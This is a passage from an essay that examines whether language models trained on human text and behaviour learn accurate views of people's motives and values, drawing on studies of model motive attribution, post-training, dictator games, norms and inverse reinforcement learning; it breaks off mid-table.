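In a similar case, an insurance employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. When 201 participants explained in their own words why he acted as he did, between 8.5 and 16.3 percent, depending on the version, named a hostile motive such as revenge. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version, and 0 to 1 percent of its completions included a hostile motive.

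When Wu and Shi then added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, the share of hostile motives rose to between 55 and 93 percent. An equally long sentence about Stephan moving his armchair left it at 0 to 7 percent. Gemma can evidently attribute malice, but it almost never did so until the story supplied a reason.

The human percentages correspond to about 23 people out of 201, so the exact range isn't very reliable, but the gap is too large to be an accident. Shorter answers don't explain the gap either. In the version where Stephan reported the matter internally, people and Gemma both named about 1.7 motives per answer, yet 11.8 percent of people mentioned a hostile motive and Gemma never did.

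The same data cast doubt on the second half of the paper's title. In that version, people and Gemma both named duty or concern for others about 122 times per 100 answers. In the versions where Stephan went to the regulator or a newspaper, Gemma named them less often than people did. The surplus of virtue appears when models rate statements written by someone else, but seems to disappear when Gemma uses its own words.

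### Reading the motive inside the model

Gemma's low ratings for malice could mean that the model doesn't represent the idea that Bauer meant harm, or that it represents the idea but leaves it out of the answer. Wu and Shi used *linear probes* to distinguish these explanations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside a model at one point in its processing and predicts some property of the text, in this case whether somebody in it acted from a given motive.

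Wu and Shi wrote descriptions of 70 everyday events, such as somebody telling a coach or a landlord about a problem, in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the person's motive. The probes learned to tell these versions apart. Wu and Shi then applied the probes to the Bauer story at the point where Gemma was about to give its rating. They put the probe's reading and the rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite one. These are the results for the version in which Bauer told the compliance office.

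| Motive | Internal reading | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the rating and the internal reading are both close to zero, so Gemma's ratings don't seem to leave out much. For duty and concern, the rating is far above the internal reading. Gemma rated Bauer higher on duty than it rated people in the texts that stated duty outright. The results were similar when Bauer went to the authorities.

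The evidence against hidden malice is weaker than it looks. In both versions that Wu and Shi chose in advance for their test, the rating for intent to harm was slightly below the internal reading, by 0.12 and 0.15. They report uncertainty ranges of −0.12 to 0.06 and −0.15 to 0.06, and treat the differences as indistinguishable from zero. But an estimate should normally lie well inside its range, and these two lie at the edge. The resampling method probably pulls the ranges upwards, so a small amount of suppression remains possible, though it would be smaller than the effect of the grudge, which raised the internal reading by 0.24.

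Wu and Shi also changed the numbers inside the model directly. Pushing them towards intent to harm raised both hostile ratings to about the human level, but it also raised the rating for concern, which was already too high. No single push reproduced the whole human pattern.

A probe can miss information that the model stores in some other form, and the study used this one on a single medium-sized model. Both stories are about whistleblowers at work. The study measured motives, so it doesn't show whether Gemma accurately represents how many people lie or steal.

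It also can't show whether Gemma is wrong about Bauer. Bauer is fictional, so nobody knows what he wanted, and the human answers are only guesses. In the Reddit study by Lee and colleagues, people overestimated the share of toxic accounts more than tenfold. A model that attributed less malice than people do might be more accurate.

### Models as stand-ins for people

Some psychologists hope to use models in place of human participants, and tests of this idea have produced a good deal more evidence about what models get wrong. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the scenarios resembled text the model had already seen, so they changed a few words in 30 of them, and in one case a single letter.

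| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shave him | +0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly mosquito | +1.22 | −3.28 |

When a scenario's meaning changed, people changed their judgements, but GPT-4o-mini's answers mostly stayed the same. Schröder and colleagues argue that we should expect models to respond like people only when the text resembles their training text, because training rewards similarity of wording rather than of meaning. That is too strong as a general claim, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model and larger models make fewer such mistakes. Even so, the 0.95 correlation on familiar scenarios may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

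Ratings of the original scenarios also suggest that models are not simply kind. GPT-4o-mini rated the bad acts as worse than people did, and often rated the good acts as better. Looking after a sick sister's five children got 3.89 from the model and 3.40 from people. The model's ratings also reflected little of the disagreement among people. For the same act, their standard deviation was 0.04, compared with 1.17 for people's ratings. Such ratings would give a machine a rough estimate of the average person's view, but not of how many people disagree with it.

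In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had five models play invented people and answer questions about how willing they would be to help, donate, volunteer and so on. GPT-3.5's answers showed more willingness than those of the 54 humans who did the same tasks. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 were close to the human level, while DeepSeek-v3 and Llama 3 were below it. These are questionnaire answers, and people probably overstate their willingness to help, so even a model that matched the human answers might overestimate what people do.

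### Before and after post-training

Developers post-train models to give answers that raters like and to solve problems correctly, not to describe people accurately. If this makes models less accurate about people, a *base model*, which has had only pretraining, should predict human behaviour better than the post-trained version.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The main test used 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games, such as whether to accept an offer in a negotiation. For each decision, the researchers gave both models the history of the game so far and recorded the probability each assigned to each choice. The model whose probabilities correlated better with the real decisions won the comparison.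 The researchers discarded pairs in which neither model predicted well or the answers were unusable.

| Task | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's choices much better than post-trained models when the players had a history with each other, and worse when they didn't. Even in the longer games, the post-trained models predicted the first round better. In bargaining, they beat the base models 61 to 32 in that round but lost 4 to 82 in the later ones. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model towards how people should behave. How people should behave is a good guide to what they do in a single simple decision, but a poor one after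 somebody has bluffed or broken a promise and the other player wants to retaliate.

However, "how people should behave" could mean either the behaviour that raters approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, or the *Nash equilibrium*, the combination of choices at which no player could do better by changing only their own. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models' were, with average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28. But in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. Predictions closer to the equilibrium make people look more calculating and not necessarily nicer, which fits what Liu and colleagues found about gambles.

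Correlations also can't show the direction of an error. A model that overestimated every chance of cooperation by 20 percentage points would have the same correlation with people's choices as one that was exactly right. So Shapira and colleagues show that post-training makes these predictions worse in long games, but not that it makes them too charitable. (Their participants were also playing against language models, although most didn't know it.)

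A much larger comparison also found a loss of accuracy, but a smaller one. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people in psychology experiments. They measured the probability each model gave to what the participant actually did. Base models beat their post-trained versions in nearly every comparison, but the average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

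The gap is growing, though. Among Qwen models trained to follow instructions, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Base models are getting better at predicting people, which is encouraging for the third premise, but post-training now takes away more of what they have learned. Telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality and other details didn't help it predict that person's answers, but training on human responses did. Centaur, which was trained on an earlier part of the collection, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it hadn't seen. So the damage comes from what developers train models to do, not from further training as such.

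### A small preference and a large effect

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, explain mathematically why training on people's preferences makes a model less like people. The usual method rewards answers that raters prefer, and penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. The result of this compromise is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / *β*)

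The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts out giving a hostile motive in 11 percent of its answers, as the people who wrote about Stephan did. Raters slightly prefer the other answers, which earn one extra point of reward, and *β* is 0.5. The odds of a non-hostile answer then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the hostile share falls to 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.89 × 7.4), or 1.6 percent. A mild preference for charitable answers could produce a gap about as large as the one Wu and Shi found.

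But by the same formula, the hostile share would have risen if raters had preferred suspicious answers. Yuan and colleagues show that a model that starts out like people stays like them only if the reward is the same for every answer. They tested this on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Models trained to favour popular answers, unpopular answers or answers picked at random were all worse at predicting new human answers than a model trained on all the answers equally.

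A model that doesn't start out like people could in theory become more like them if raters preferred the human features it lacked. Yuan and colleagues looked for such a preference in three collections of human preference data and found no consistent sign of it. Once the researchers had allowed for the length of the answers, raters were no more likely to choose the more human-like one.

### Why do models look charitable?

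Text mentions murder far more often than hugs, yet language models trained on it attribute better motives to a whistleblower than people do. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, since it happens after the models learn from the text and before they answer questions.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Reporting bias affects how often hostile acts appear in text, whereas Wu and Shi supplied the act and asked about the reason for it. A newspaper archive could be full of reports of robberies and still portray nearly every whistleblower as a hero, so even a model trained only on that archive might describe Dr Bauer favourably.

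Writers also usually tell the reader about a relevant grudge. If Stephan reports his colleagues out of spite, the story will normally mention what they did to him. Grudges in real offices often go unmentioned, but a model calibrated to stories could reasonably infer that there was no grudge if the text didn't mention one, and would change its answer if it did. Gemma behaved this way. This explanation is a guess, but having a base model complete the sentence about Stephan could test it. If the base model also named hardly any hostile motives, post-training could not be the main cause.

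Wu and Shi had the base version of Gemma rate the texts, but couldn't usefully compare its ratings with those of the post-trained version. The base model's ratings for texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite differed by only about half a point, compared with about two and a half points for the post-trained version. In the internal readings, intent to harm was no stronger in the base model than in the post-trained one, which suggests that post-training didn't remove it. This evidence is weak, because only two of the base model's layers passed the checks for that probe.

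The extra virtue looks more like an assistant's way of answering. Gemma's ratings for duty and concern were well above its internal readings, but the gap disappeared when it answered in free text. A customer service worker might likewise tick "strongly agree" beside a compliment he wouldn't have come up with on his own. Wu and Shi can't say whether post-training taught Gemma to do this.

At least in games, post-training changed the models' predictions as well as their manner. Base models still beat post-trained ones by about five to one when Shapira and colleagues gave both the same plain text, and by a similar margin when both got a chat format. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to play a selfish person, didn't help the post-trained ones catch up.

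The results also depend heavily on the measure. The charitable ones come mainly from judgements of motive, and mainly from one kind of story. Two recent models underestimated how much money people return, and GPT-4o-mini judged bad acts more harshly than people did. The whistleblower result therefore doesn't show that language models are generally too optimistic about people.

None of these studies tests whether a model can estimate how many people would lie about a coin flip or report a lost wallet, although Hugh-Jones has measured the first and Cohn and colleagues the second. Asking a base model and its post-trained version for both figures would show whether either one overestimates or underestimates people's honesty, which correlations can't show. But a model that answered "51 percent" for the wallets with money might only be repeating a figure from its training data, so a convincing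 test would need unpublished results.

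## Whether common conduct shows what people value

Suppose a camera in an office kitchen shows nine people in ten leaving their dirty mugs in the sink. A machine that counted correctly would have an accurate record of what people in that office do. The count would not establish that they want a sink full of mugs, that they approve of leaving mugs there, or that leaving them is right, though the machine might infer any of these. The same people may complain about the sink every day.

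The fourth premise is that what people often do shows what they value. A machine could get every frequency right and still be wrong about people's values, because people can do things without wanting to or approving of them, and can want things they don't approve of. Something also isn't right just because people do it, want it or approve of it.

### Litter on a garage floor

Psychologists call what people commonly do a *descriptive norm* and what people commonly approve or disapprove of an *injunctive norm*. The two are easy to confuse because people usually approve of what they usually do. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated them by studying littering, which many people do even though most disapprove of it.

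In one of their experiments, the team covered the floor of a hospital parking garage with handbills, cigarette butts and paper cups. They left the litter scattered for some visitors and swept it into three large piles for others. The amount was the same, but the piles also suggested that somebody disapproved of littering. On the way to their cars, about half the visitors saw a member of the team drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor. All 127 visitors then found a handbill under their windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby.

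Among visitors who had seen someone drop a handbill, 45 percent littered when rubbish was strewn across the floor, but only 18 percent did so when it was in piles. Among visitors who hadn't seen this, the rates were 33 and 29 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger difference comes from only 59 people, so its exact size is uncertain. The idea for the experiment came from an earlier one, in which the wind blew the litter into a neat line against a wall and hardly anybody added to it.

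A machine that only counted handbills would learn the same thing from both floors and miss the piles, which changed what people did next. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, a follow-up, found that reminding people of the injunctive norm (what people approve of) reduced littering in clean and dirty places alike, even when they were reminded in a different place. Reminders of what people commonly do had a much less general effect. If that holds for other kinds of conduct, a machine trying to predict how people will behave somewhere new may learn more from what they approve of than from a count of what they did elsewhere.

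### Apples, cigarettes and kidneys

Economists have often tried to infer what people want directly from their choices. According to the theory of *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, someone who takes an apple when she could have had an orange shows that she prefers the apple. The theory is attractive because it can be applied without knowing what she is thinking.

Amartya Sen spent much of his career criticising the idea that people's choices reveal their preferences. In his essay "Rational Fools" (1977), two boys find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The other boy asks which he would have taken, and he says the small one. The other boy then asks why he is complaining, since that's the one he has. The annoyed boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, which isn't the same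 as wanting it. Sen calls such choices *commitment*, where people knowingly choose something worse for themselves than another available option, for instance because they think they ought to.

In a 1993 paper, Sen imagined a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. Her choice between an apple and nothing depends on what else is in the bowl, so no fixed ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. A defender of revealed preference can reply that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two. That description makes her choices consistent, but only an observer who already knows about table manners would think of it, and manners are part of what the machine was supposed to learn.

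People also have wants about their own wants. Harry Frankfurt (1971) described two drug addicts with the same craving. One is content with it, while the other hates it and wishes it didn't move him. Both may take the drug equally often, so an observer who only counted doses couldn't tell them apart, although the second would be grateful for help in stopping and the first would resent it.

Most smokers seem to be more like the unwilling addict. In a 2015 American government survey, 68 percent of adult smokers said they wanted to stop, 55 percent had tried in the past year, and about 7 percent had recently succeeded. A count of the cigarettes they smoke would suggest a strong and steady preference for smoking. The 68 percent may be too high, because people can easily say they want to stop without meaning it, but trying to stop is conduct too. A machine that counted the attempts would at least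 have evidence that many smokers are unhappy with smoking, since people rarely make this much effort to give up things they are happy with.

Frequency is just as poor a guide to what people admire. A few hundred Americans a year, roughly one person in a million, give a kidney to a stranger, and almost everyone thinks well of them. A machine that equated common with valued would rank kidney donation far below leaving a mug in the sink. But the machine would also be wrong to infer from this admiration that people want to donate, since most admirers don't intend to.

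### What used to be normal

The share of Americans who told Gallup they approved of marriages between white and Black people rose from 4 percent in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021. Conduct in 1958 matched opinion, since few such marriages took place and about half the states banned them. Separating descriptive norms (what people do) from injunctive norms (what people approve of) would not have helped a machine learning from Americans at the time, because both were against these marriages.

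David Hume complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morality moved from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. "Most people do this" and "most people approve of this" are both statements about what is. A machine would need a further premise to conclude what anyone ought to do. One such premise is that whatever most people approve of is right, but the 1958 poll is a good reason to reject it.

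Hume thought moral judgements came from the feelings of approval people have when they set aside their own interests and take a more general view. On his account, many of the people who answered Gallup in 1958 had probably failed to do this. But a machine that only counts answers can't distinguish the respondents who took the general view from those who didn't.

Given sixty years of polls, a machine could perhaps detect that approval of these marriages rose almost without a break, and might predict where opinion was heading. That would be a forecast of what people will approve of, which doesn't establish what they should approve of. Opinion has also moved towards cruelty at times, as it did in Germany in the 1930s.

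A defender of the fourth premise can leave out right and wrong and claim only that people who usually behave decently must care about each other. This is more plausible, but people may behave decently because of the situations they are usually in.

### Giving and taking

Most players in the dictator game give away some of their money, and economists have often concluded from this that people care about fairness. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested that conclusion by changing what the players could do.

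His players were students at the University of Maryland. Each received $5, and the dictators received another $5. In the baseline version, a dictator could give any part of the extra $5 to an anonymous partner in another room. In the second version, the dictator could also take $1 of the partner's money, and in the third, up to $5. The fourth also allowed taking up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

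| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Nearly all the giving disappeared when students could take as much as they could give, though someone who gives because she wants a stranger to have more money should have no interest in a chance to take the stranger's money. Like Sen's dinner guest, the students seem to have paid attention to what other options they had. List suggests that giving nothing looks entirely selfish when it is the meanest option available, but fairly decent when the dictator could have taken the other player's money. In an earlier experiment, Nicholas Bardsley let dictators give up to seven units or take up to two, and he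 also found that the chance to take made people less willing to give.

People look better in the version with earned money. About 66 percent of those dictators neither gave nor took, although they could have taken a stranger's $5, and only 13 of the 47 took anything. Few of these students shared their wages, but most respected somebody else's. Ordinary decency probably depends more on leaving other people's money alone than on giving cash to strangers. The groups and the sums were small, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as rates for people in general.

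Outside the laboratory, people can nearly always take as well as give. The baseline dictator game, in which players can only give, is therefore the least realistic version, but economists have run it most often. A model that learned about generosity from published dictator games would have learned mostly from players who could not take money from the other player.

### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber tested whether generous players want the other person to do well or only want to avoid looking mean. One player, the dictator, chose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the partner $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When dictators could see both players' payoffs, 74 percent chose B, which cost them $1 and gave the partner $4 more.

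In another version, A still paid the dictator $6 and B still paid $5, but a coin flip had decided which option was better for the partner. The dictator could click a button to find out for free, but many didn't. In the games where A was worse for the partner, only 37 percent of dictators chose B.

Anyone willing to pay a dollar for the partner's sake should be willing to click a button. Some of the 74 percent therefore seem to have cared less about the partner's money than about not being someone who had knowingly taken it.

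Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, wondered whether the clicking itself put people off, since it took effort and delayed their payment. They replaced the button with two folders, so that finding out and not finding out took the same effort, and arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The share choosing B was 78 percent with open payoffs and 22 percent with hidden ones, but the experiment was small. It had 54 students, half of them dictators, and the percentages fit seven people out of nine and two out of nine.

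*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies of the game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45 percent, avoided the information, compared with 44 percent in the original study. *Ignorance by choice*, a larger meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, found that 40 percent of 6,531 participants avoided it.

Some of this ignorance probably comes from laziness rather than guile. The rate of ignorance ranged from 16 to 73 percent across the 14 studies. In one experiment, it fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to see the payoffs, and fell further when they would see them unless they asked not to. Grossman and Hua also list null results, including some from Norway, and note that inattention may explain a sizeable portion of the ignorance. More than half of participants did look, and in the original experiment, three-quarters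 of those who looked and found a conflict chose the fair option.

People who don't find out what their choices involve are a problem for any machine that learns from those choices. A shopper who never asks who sewed a cheap shirt has not chosen to harm anybody, and a record of her purchases wouldn't show that she never asked. It would show that she likes cheap shirts, but not whether she would still buy them if she knew how the factory treated its workers.

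### Sixteen hours without police

On 7 October 1969 Montreal's police went on strike for more pay, and the firefighters joined them. Steven Pinker, then a teenager in the city, wrote in *The Blank Slate* that the day ended his belief in anarchism.

Time's *Canada City Without Cops* reported six bank robberies, more than 100 looted shops, twelve fires, two men shot dead and nearly $3 million in damage. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* puts the damage at about $2 million, and lists one dead police officer, about 30 injured people and over 100 arrests. The disorder lasted around 16 hours, until the army ended it.

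Pinker's lesson is right about some people in Montreal but not about most. Greater Montreal had about 2.5 million people. If twenty people looted each of 100 shops, there were 2,000 looters, less than a tenth of one percent of the population. Typical conduct hardly changed, because nearly everybody still didn't loot shops or rob banks, but average conduct, weighted by its effects, got much worse within hours.

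The strike, too, was an imperfect test of what people do without police. Separatists had been holding violent demonstrations and setting off bombs, and taxi drivers had a long-standing grievance against the Murray Hill company. The police officer died in a confrontation at the company's garage. Some of the violence came from people who were already angry and saw a chance to act on it, so it shows little about how the average resident would behave without police. On the other hand, the strike lasted only sixteen hours, and people may keep to old habits for a day but drop them over a month.

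The German occupiers arrested Copenhagen's police in September 1944, and only an improvised watch corps replaced them until the war ended the following May. According to the Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenæs, robberies rose from about ten a month to over a hundred. Fraud and embezzlement rose much less. Victims of embezzlement usually know who did it, so an embezzler risks his reputation even without police. Other troubles of the occupation might also have encouraged robbery, but they don't as easily explain why it rose so much more than fraud and embezzlement.

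Police strikes in Brazil have been deadlier. Mancha studied the strikes between 2000 and 2020 and found that daily homicides rose 45 percent above their average. The estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could have been under 15 percent or over 75. Nearly all the additional victims were men. Mancha also warns that where criminal groups are fighting over the drug trade, researchers have to separate the effect of that conflict from the effect of losing the police. If gangs use a strike to take revenge on rivals, the rise in homicides shows how gang members behave without police, but not how their neighbours do.

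### After the flood

Police are also scarce after an earthquake or a flood, but people usually behave differently. The sociologists Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963 and studied disasters for decades. They found that survivors mostly rescue, feed and shelter each other, and that looting is rare.

When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the press reported rapes and murders in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands of people had taken shelter. Officials later counted six deaths there, none a murder. Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli (2006) described a group of friends in the city who called themselves the Robin Hood Looters. They got their own families out, then stayed to rescue neighbours by boat. They took food and water from abandoned homes, so a machine that counted break-ins would classify them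 as burglars.

Much of this research relies on interviews with survivors, who may find it easier to remember helping someone than pushing past them. Quarantelli also described an exception on the Caribbean island of St Croix, where looting was widespread after Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and some of the police joined in.

New York lost power in 1965, 1977 and 2003, which allows a rough comparison within one city. The 1965 and 2003 blackouts were mostly calm. In 1977, on a hot night during a financial crisis, looters hit about 1,600 shops and the police arrested more than 3,000 people. Many New Yorkers had lived through both the 1965 and 1977 blackouts, and it seems unlikely that their values had collapsed in between.

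Evidence from shipwrecks is less encouraging. Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson (2012) studied 18 maritime disasters involving more than 15,000 people. Men were more likely to survive than women, and captains and crew more likely than passengers. Strength and familiarity with the ship probably explain some of this, but "women and children first" was not the general practice, though it did hold on the *Titanic*. People on a sinking ship may have only a few minutes and too few boats, while flood survivors have days of shared work and neighbours they will see again.

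Good conduct seems to reflect both values and circumstances. Most people in Montreal didn't loot when they could have, and most of List's students didn't take a stranger's wages. But a small change in people's options, their knowledge or the behaviour of those around them often changed their conduct a great deal. A machine would need to learn how people's conduct varies with their situation, which a single rate can't show.

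### Situations that hardly appear in the data

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne, and Glaucon claims that anyone else with the ring would behave no better. A count of ordinary conduct can't show whether Glaucon is right, because so little of it takes place when people are sure they won't be caught.

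Suppose one interaction in 100,000 gives somebody great power over another person with no risk of punishment. If people never abused that power, the overall rate of decent interactions would be only a thousandth of a percentage point higher than if they always did. A machine could therefore measure the overall rate very accurately and still be unable to predict what people do with unchecked power.

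Experiments can create such situations on a small scale. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let some participants lead a group and decide how much everyone earned. Leaders could choose an option that paid them more but reduced the group's total. Those with more followers chose it more often, as did those with more options. In a second experiment with 240 participants, people who scored high on a measure of honesty behaved better at first, but this did not protect them from the effect of power over time. The leaders had only a few followers and controlled small sums of money, so how far the results apply to governments is a matter of judgement.

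History books are full of people with real power, but these people are also a biased sample. Most of them sought power, so their conduct may show more about people who seek it than about what the rest of us would do in their place. The worst of them also had some control over what their contemporaries wrote down.

### Blame and apology

A good reply to much of this is that people's reactions to each other's acts are also behaviour, so a machine watching people observes those reactions as well as the acts.

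In the kitchens and villages Rossi studied, people usually gave a reason when they refused a small request but hardly ever when they granted one. An observer who knew nothing about manners could infer from this that people thought refusals needed an excuse. Reactions also distinguish between more serious acts that are equally common. A town might have one robbery and one kidney donation in a year, but people imprison the robber and celebrate the donor. Blame and guilt can also show which common acts people regret, and a machine can learn from what people write about tyrants that they disapprove of tyranny, even though very few of them have had the opportunity to be tyrants.

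People constantly complain about lies, including the people who tell them, and this answers the objection that a machine which learns from human behaviour will learn that lying and stealing are fine. But the answer replaces the fourth premise instead of supporting it. We now infer people's values from what they approve of, and how often they do something no longer matters much.

Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park steal fossilised wood, and some later post it back with apologies. The park can't return the pieces to where they came from, so it keeps them in what staff call the "conscience pile". In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) borrowed wood from this pile, laid out marked pieces along the paths and put up one of four signs.

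| Sign | Marked pieces stolen |
|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.9% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.0% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 5.3% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.7% |

Theft was highest with the sign that resembled the park's own warnings about losing 14 tons a year. The park meant to express disapproval, but it also told visitors that stealing was common. Cialdini and colleagues didn't include a group that saw no sign, so their results don't show whether this sign increased theft or only prevented less of it than the others did. The difference between the two signs about past visitors was also small enough to be chance.

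Both of those signs could be true. If each thief took one piece, about 55 of the 2,655 visitors in the experiment, or 2 percent, were thieves. *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, a separate field study, found a theft rate of 2.1 percent without any special intervention, although about 12 tons disappeared every year. A machine reading complaints about theft has to learn that people disapprove of it without concluding that nearly everybody does it, which some visitors apparently found hard.

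### Whose blame counts?

In 1961, Black and white activists known as the Freedom Riders travelled together on buses through the American South to challenge segregation. Mobs beat them and set fire to one of the buses. Gallup found that 61 percent of Americans who had heard of the riders disapproved of what they were doing. A machine that judged people by counting how many others blamed them might well have marked the riders as wrongdoers that year, and its verdict would have accurately reflected public opinion.

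Developers could tell the machine to give more weight to blame from some people, such as those who know the facts and have nothing to gain. But deciding whose judgement deserves extra weight is itself a moral decision, and the machine can't make it by counting instances of blame.

The problem is less serious where people agree. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) searched descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. But people in these societies mostly cooperated within their own group, and someone can respect a neighbour's property while raiding other groups. The Freedom Riders' opponents would probably have endorsed all seven kinds of cooperation too.

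Whether blame gets recorded also depends on who is doing the blaming. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to write, and Southern courts generally refused to hear their testimony against white people. As a result, enslaved people, who had the most reason to blame slaveholders, were the least able to put that blame on record.

Other kinds of blame get into the record too easily. William Brady and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets and found that users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. A machine that learned from Twitter what people disapprove of would largely learn which complaints earn likes and shares there.

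This bias probably does less damage than the bias in records of conduct. A machine needs accurate recording rates to learn how common murder is, but it can learn that people think murder is bad even from a badly skewed sample, because it only has to notice whether people approve or disapprove. Selective recording matters most where people disagree, or where the victims couldn't write.

### Delphi

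In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Delphi, an early attempt to train a language model on people's moral judgements instead of their acts. They assembled 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, many from American crowdworkers. Delphi learned, for example, that ignoring a phone call is rude but ignoring one during a meeting is acceptable. People who checked its answers to new questions accepted about 92 percent of them.

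After the team put Delphi online, the public soon found examples of the 8 percent of answers it got wrong. It rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. It also rated genocide as acceptable if the question added that this would make everybody happy. The researchers updated the system and stressed that it was an experiment, not a source of advice.

Better training could fix such blunders, and later models rarely make them. Zeerak Talat and colleagues raised an objection that better training doesn't answer. They argued that an average of crowdworkers' opinions describes what those workers think, but that Delphi presented it as a verdict on what is right. Hume had complained about the same move from "is" to "ought". Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was meant to be descriptive, but people who ask a machine "Should I do this?" and get the answer "You should"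 could understandably miss the distinction.

Some of the same researchers then moved away from single verdicts. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2023) built Kaleido, which lists the values, rights and duties that might bear on a situation, including ones that conflict. For a lie that spares a friend's feelings, it could list both honesty and kindness. They trained it on about 218,000 such considerations that came from GPT-4, a language model, rather than from people, though human annotators judged 91 percent of them to be good.

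## Inferring preferences from choices

Suppose a machine has a complete record of what everybody does, with every act recorded once and counted correctly. The fourth premise, that what people frequently do shows what they value, could still be false. Researchers have shown in some detail that a machine could learn surprisingly little about what people want from even a perfect record of their choices, unless it started with assumptions that the record can't supply.

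### From choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning, the technique behind Russell's proposal, searches for a reward function that would explain what a person does. Andrew Ng and Russell set out the first algorithms for it in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that economists had been doing much the same thing under another name since the 1980s. The largest published application that they know of is Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Using these estimates improved its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

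Google only needs to suggest routes that people will like, so it hardly matters whether the estimated rewards match what travellers care about. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish this use from trying to find out what somebody wants. When that is the aim, a reward function that is wrong about the person is a failure, even if it predicts well.

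Every version of the technique needs an assumption about how wants turn into acts. The simplest is that people always choose what they want most, but then anyone who returned one wallet and kept an identical one would be impossible to explain. Most researchers therefore use a noisy-choice model, which roboticists call Boltzmann rationality:

probability of an option ∝ exp(*β* × reward)

The number *β* sets how closely choices follow rewards. If *β* is 0, all options are equally likely whatever their rewards, and if it is very large, people almost always choose the one with the highest reward. Only differences between rewards matter, because adding ten points to every reward multiplies every term by the same amount.

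Suppose that 80 percent of people who find a wallet return it and 20 percent keep it. The odds of returning it are 4 to 1, so exp(*β* × difference) = 4, where the difference is the reward for returning the wallet minus the reward for keeping it. Taking the natural logarithm gives *β* × difference ≈ 1.39. We can infer this product from the data, but not *β* or the difference separately.

| *β* | Difference in reward | What people are like |
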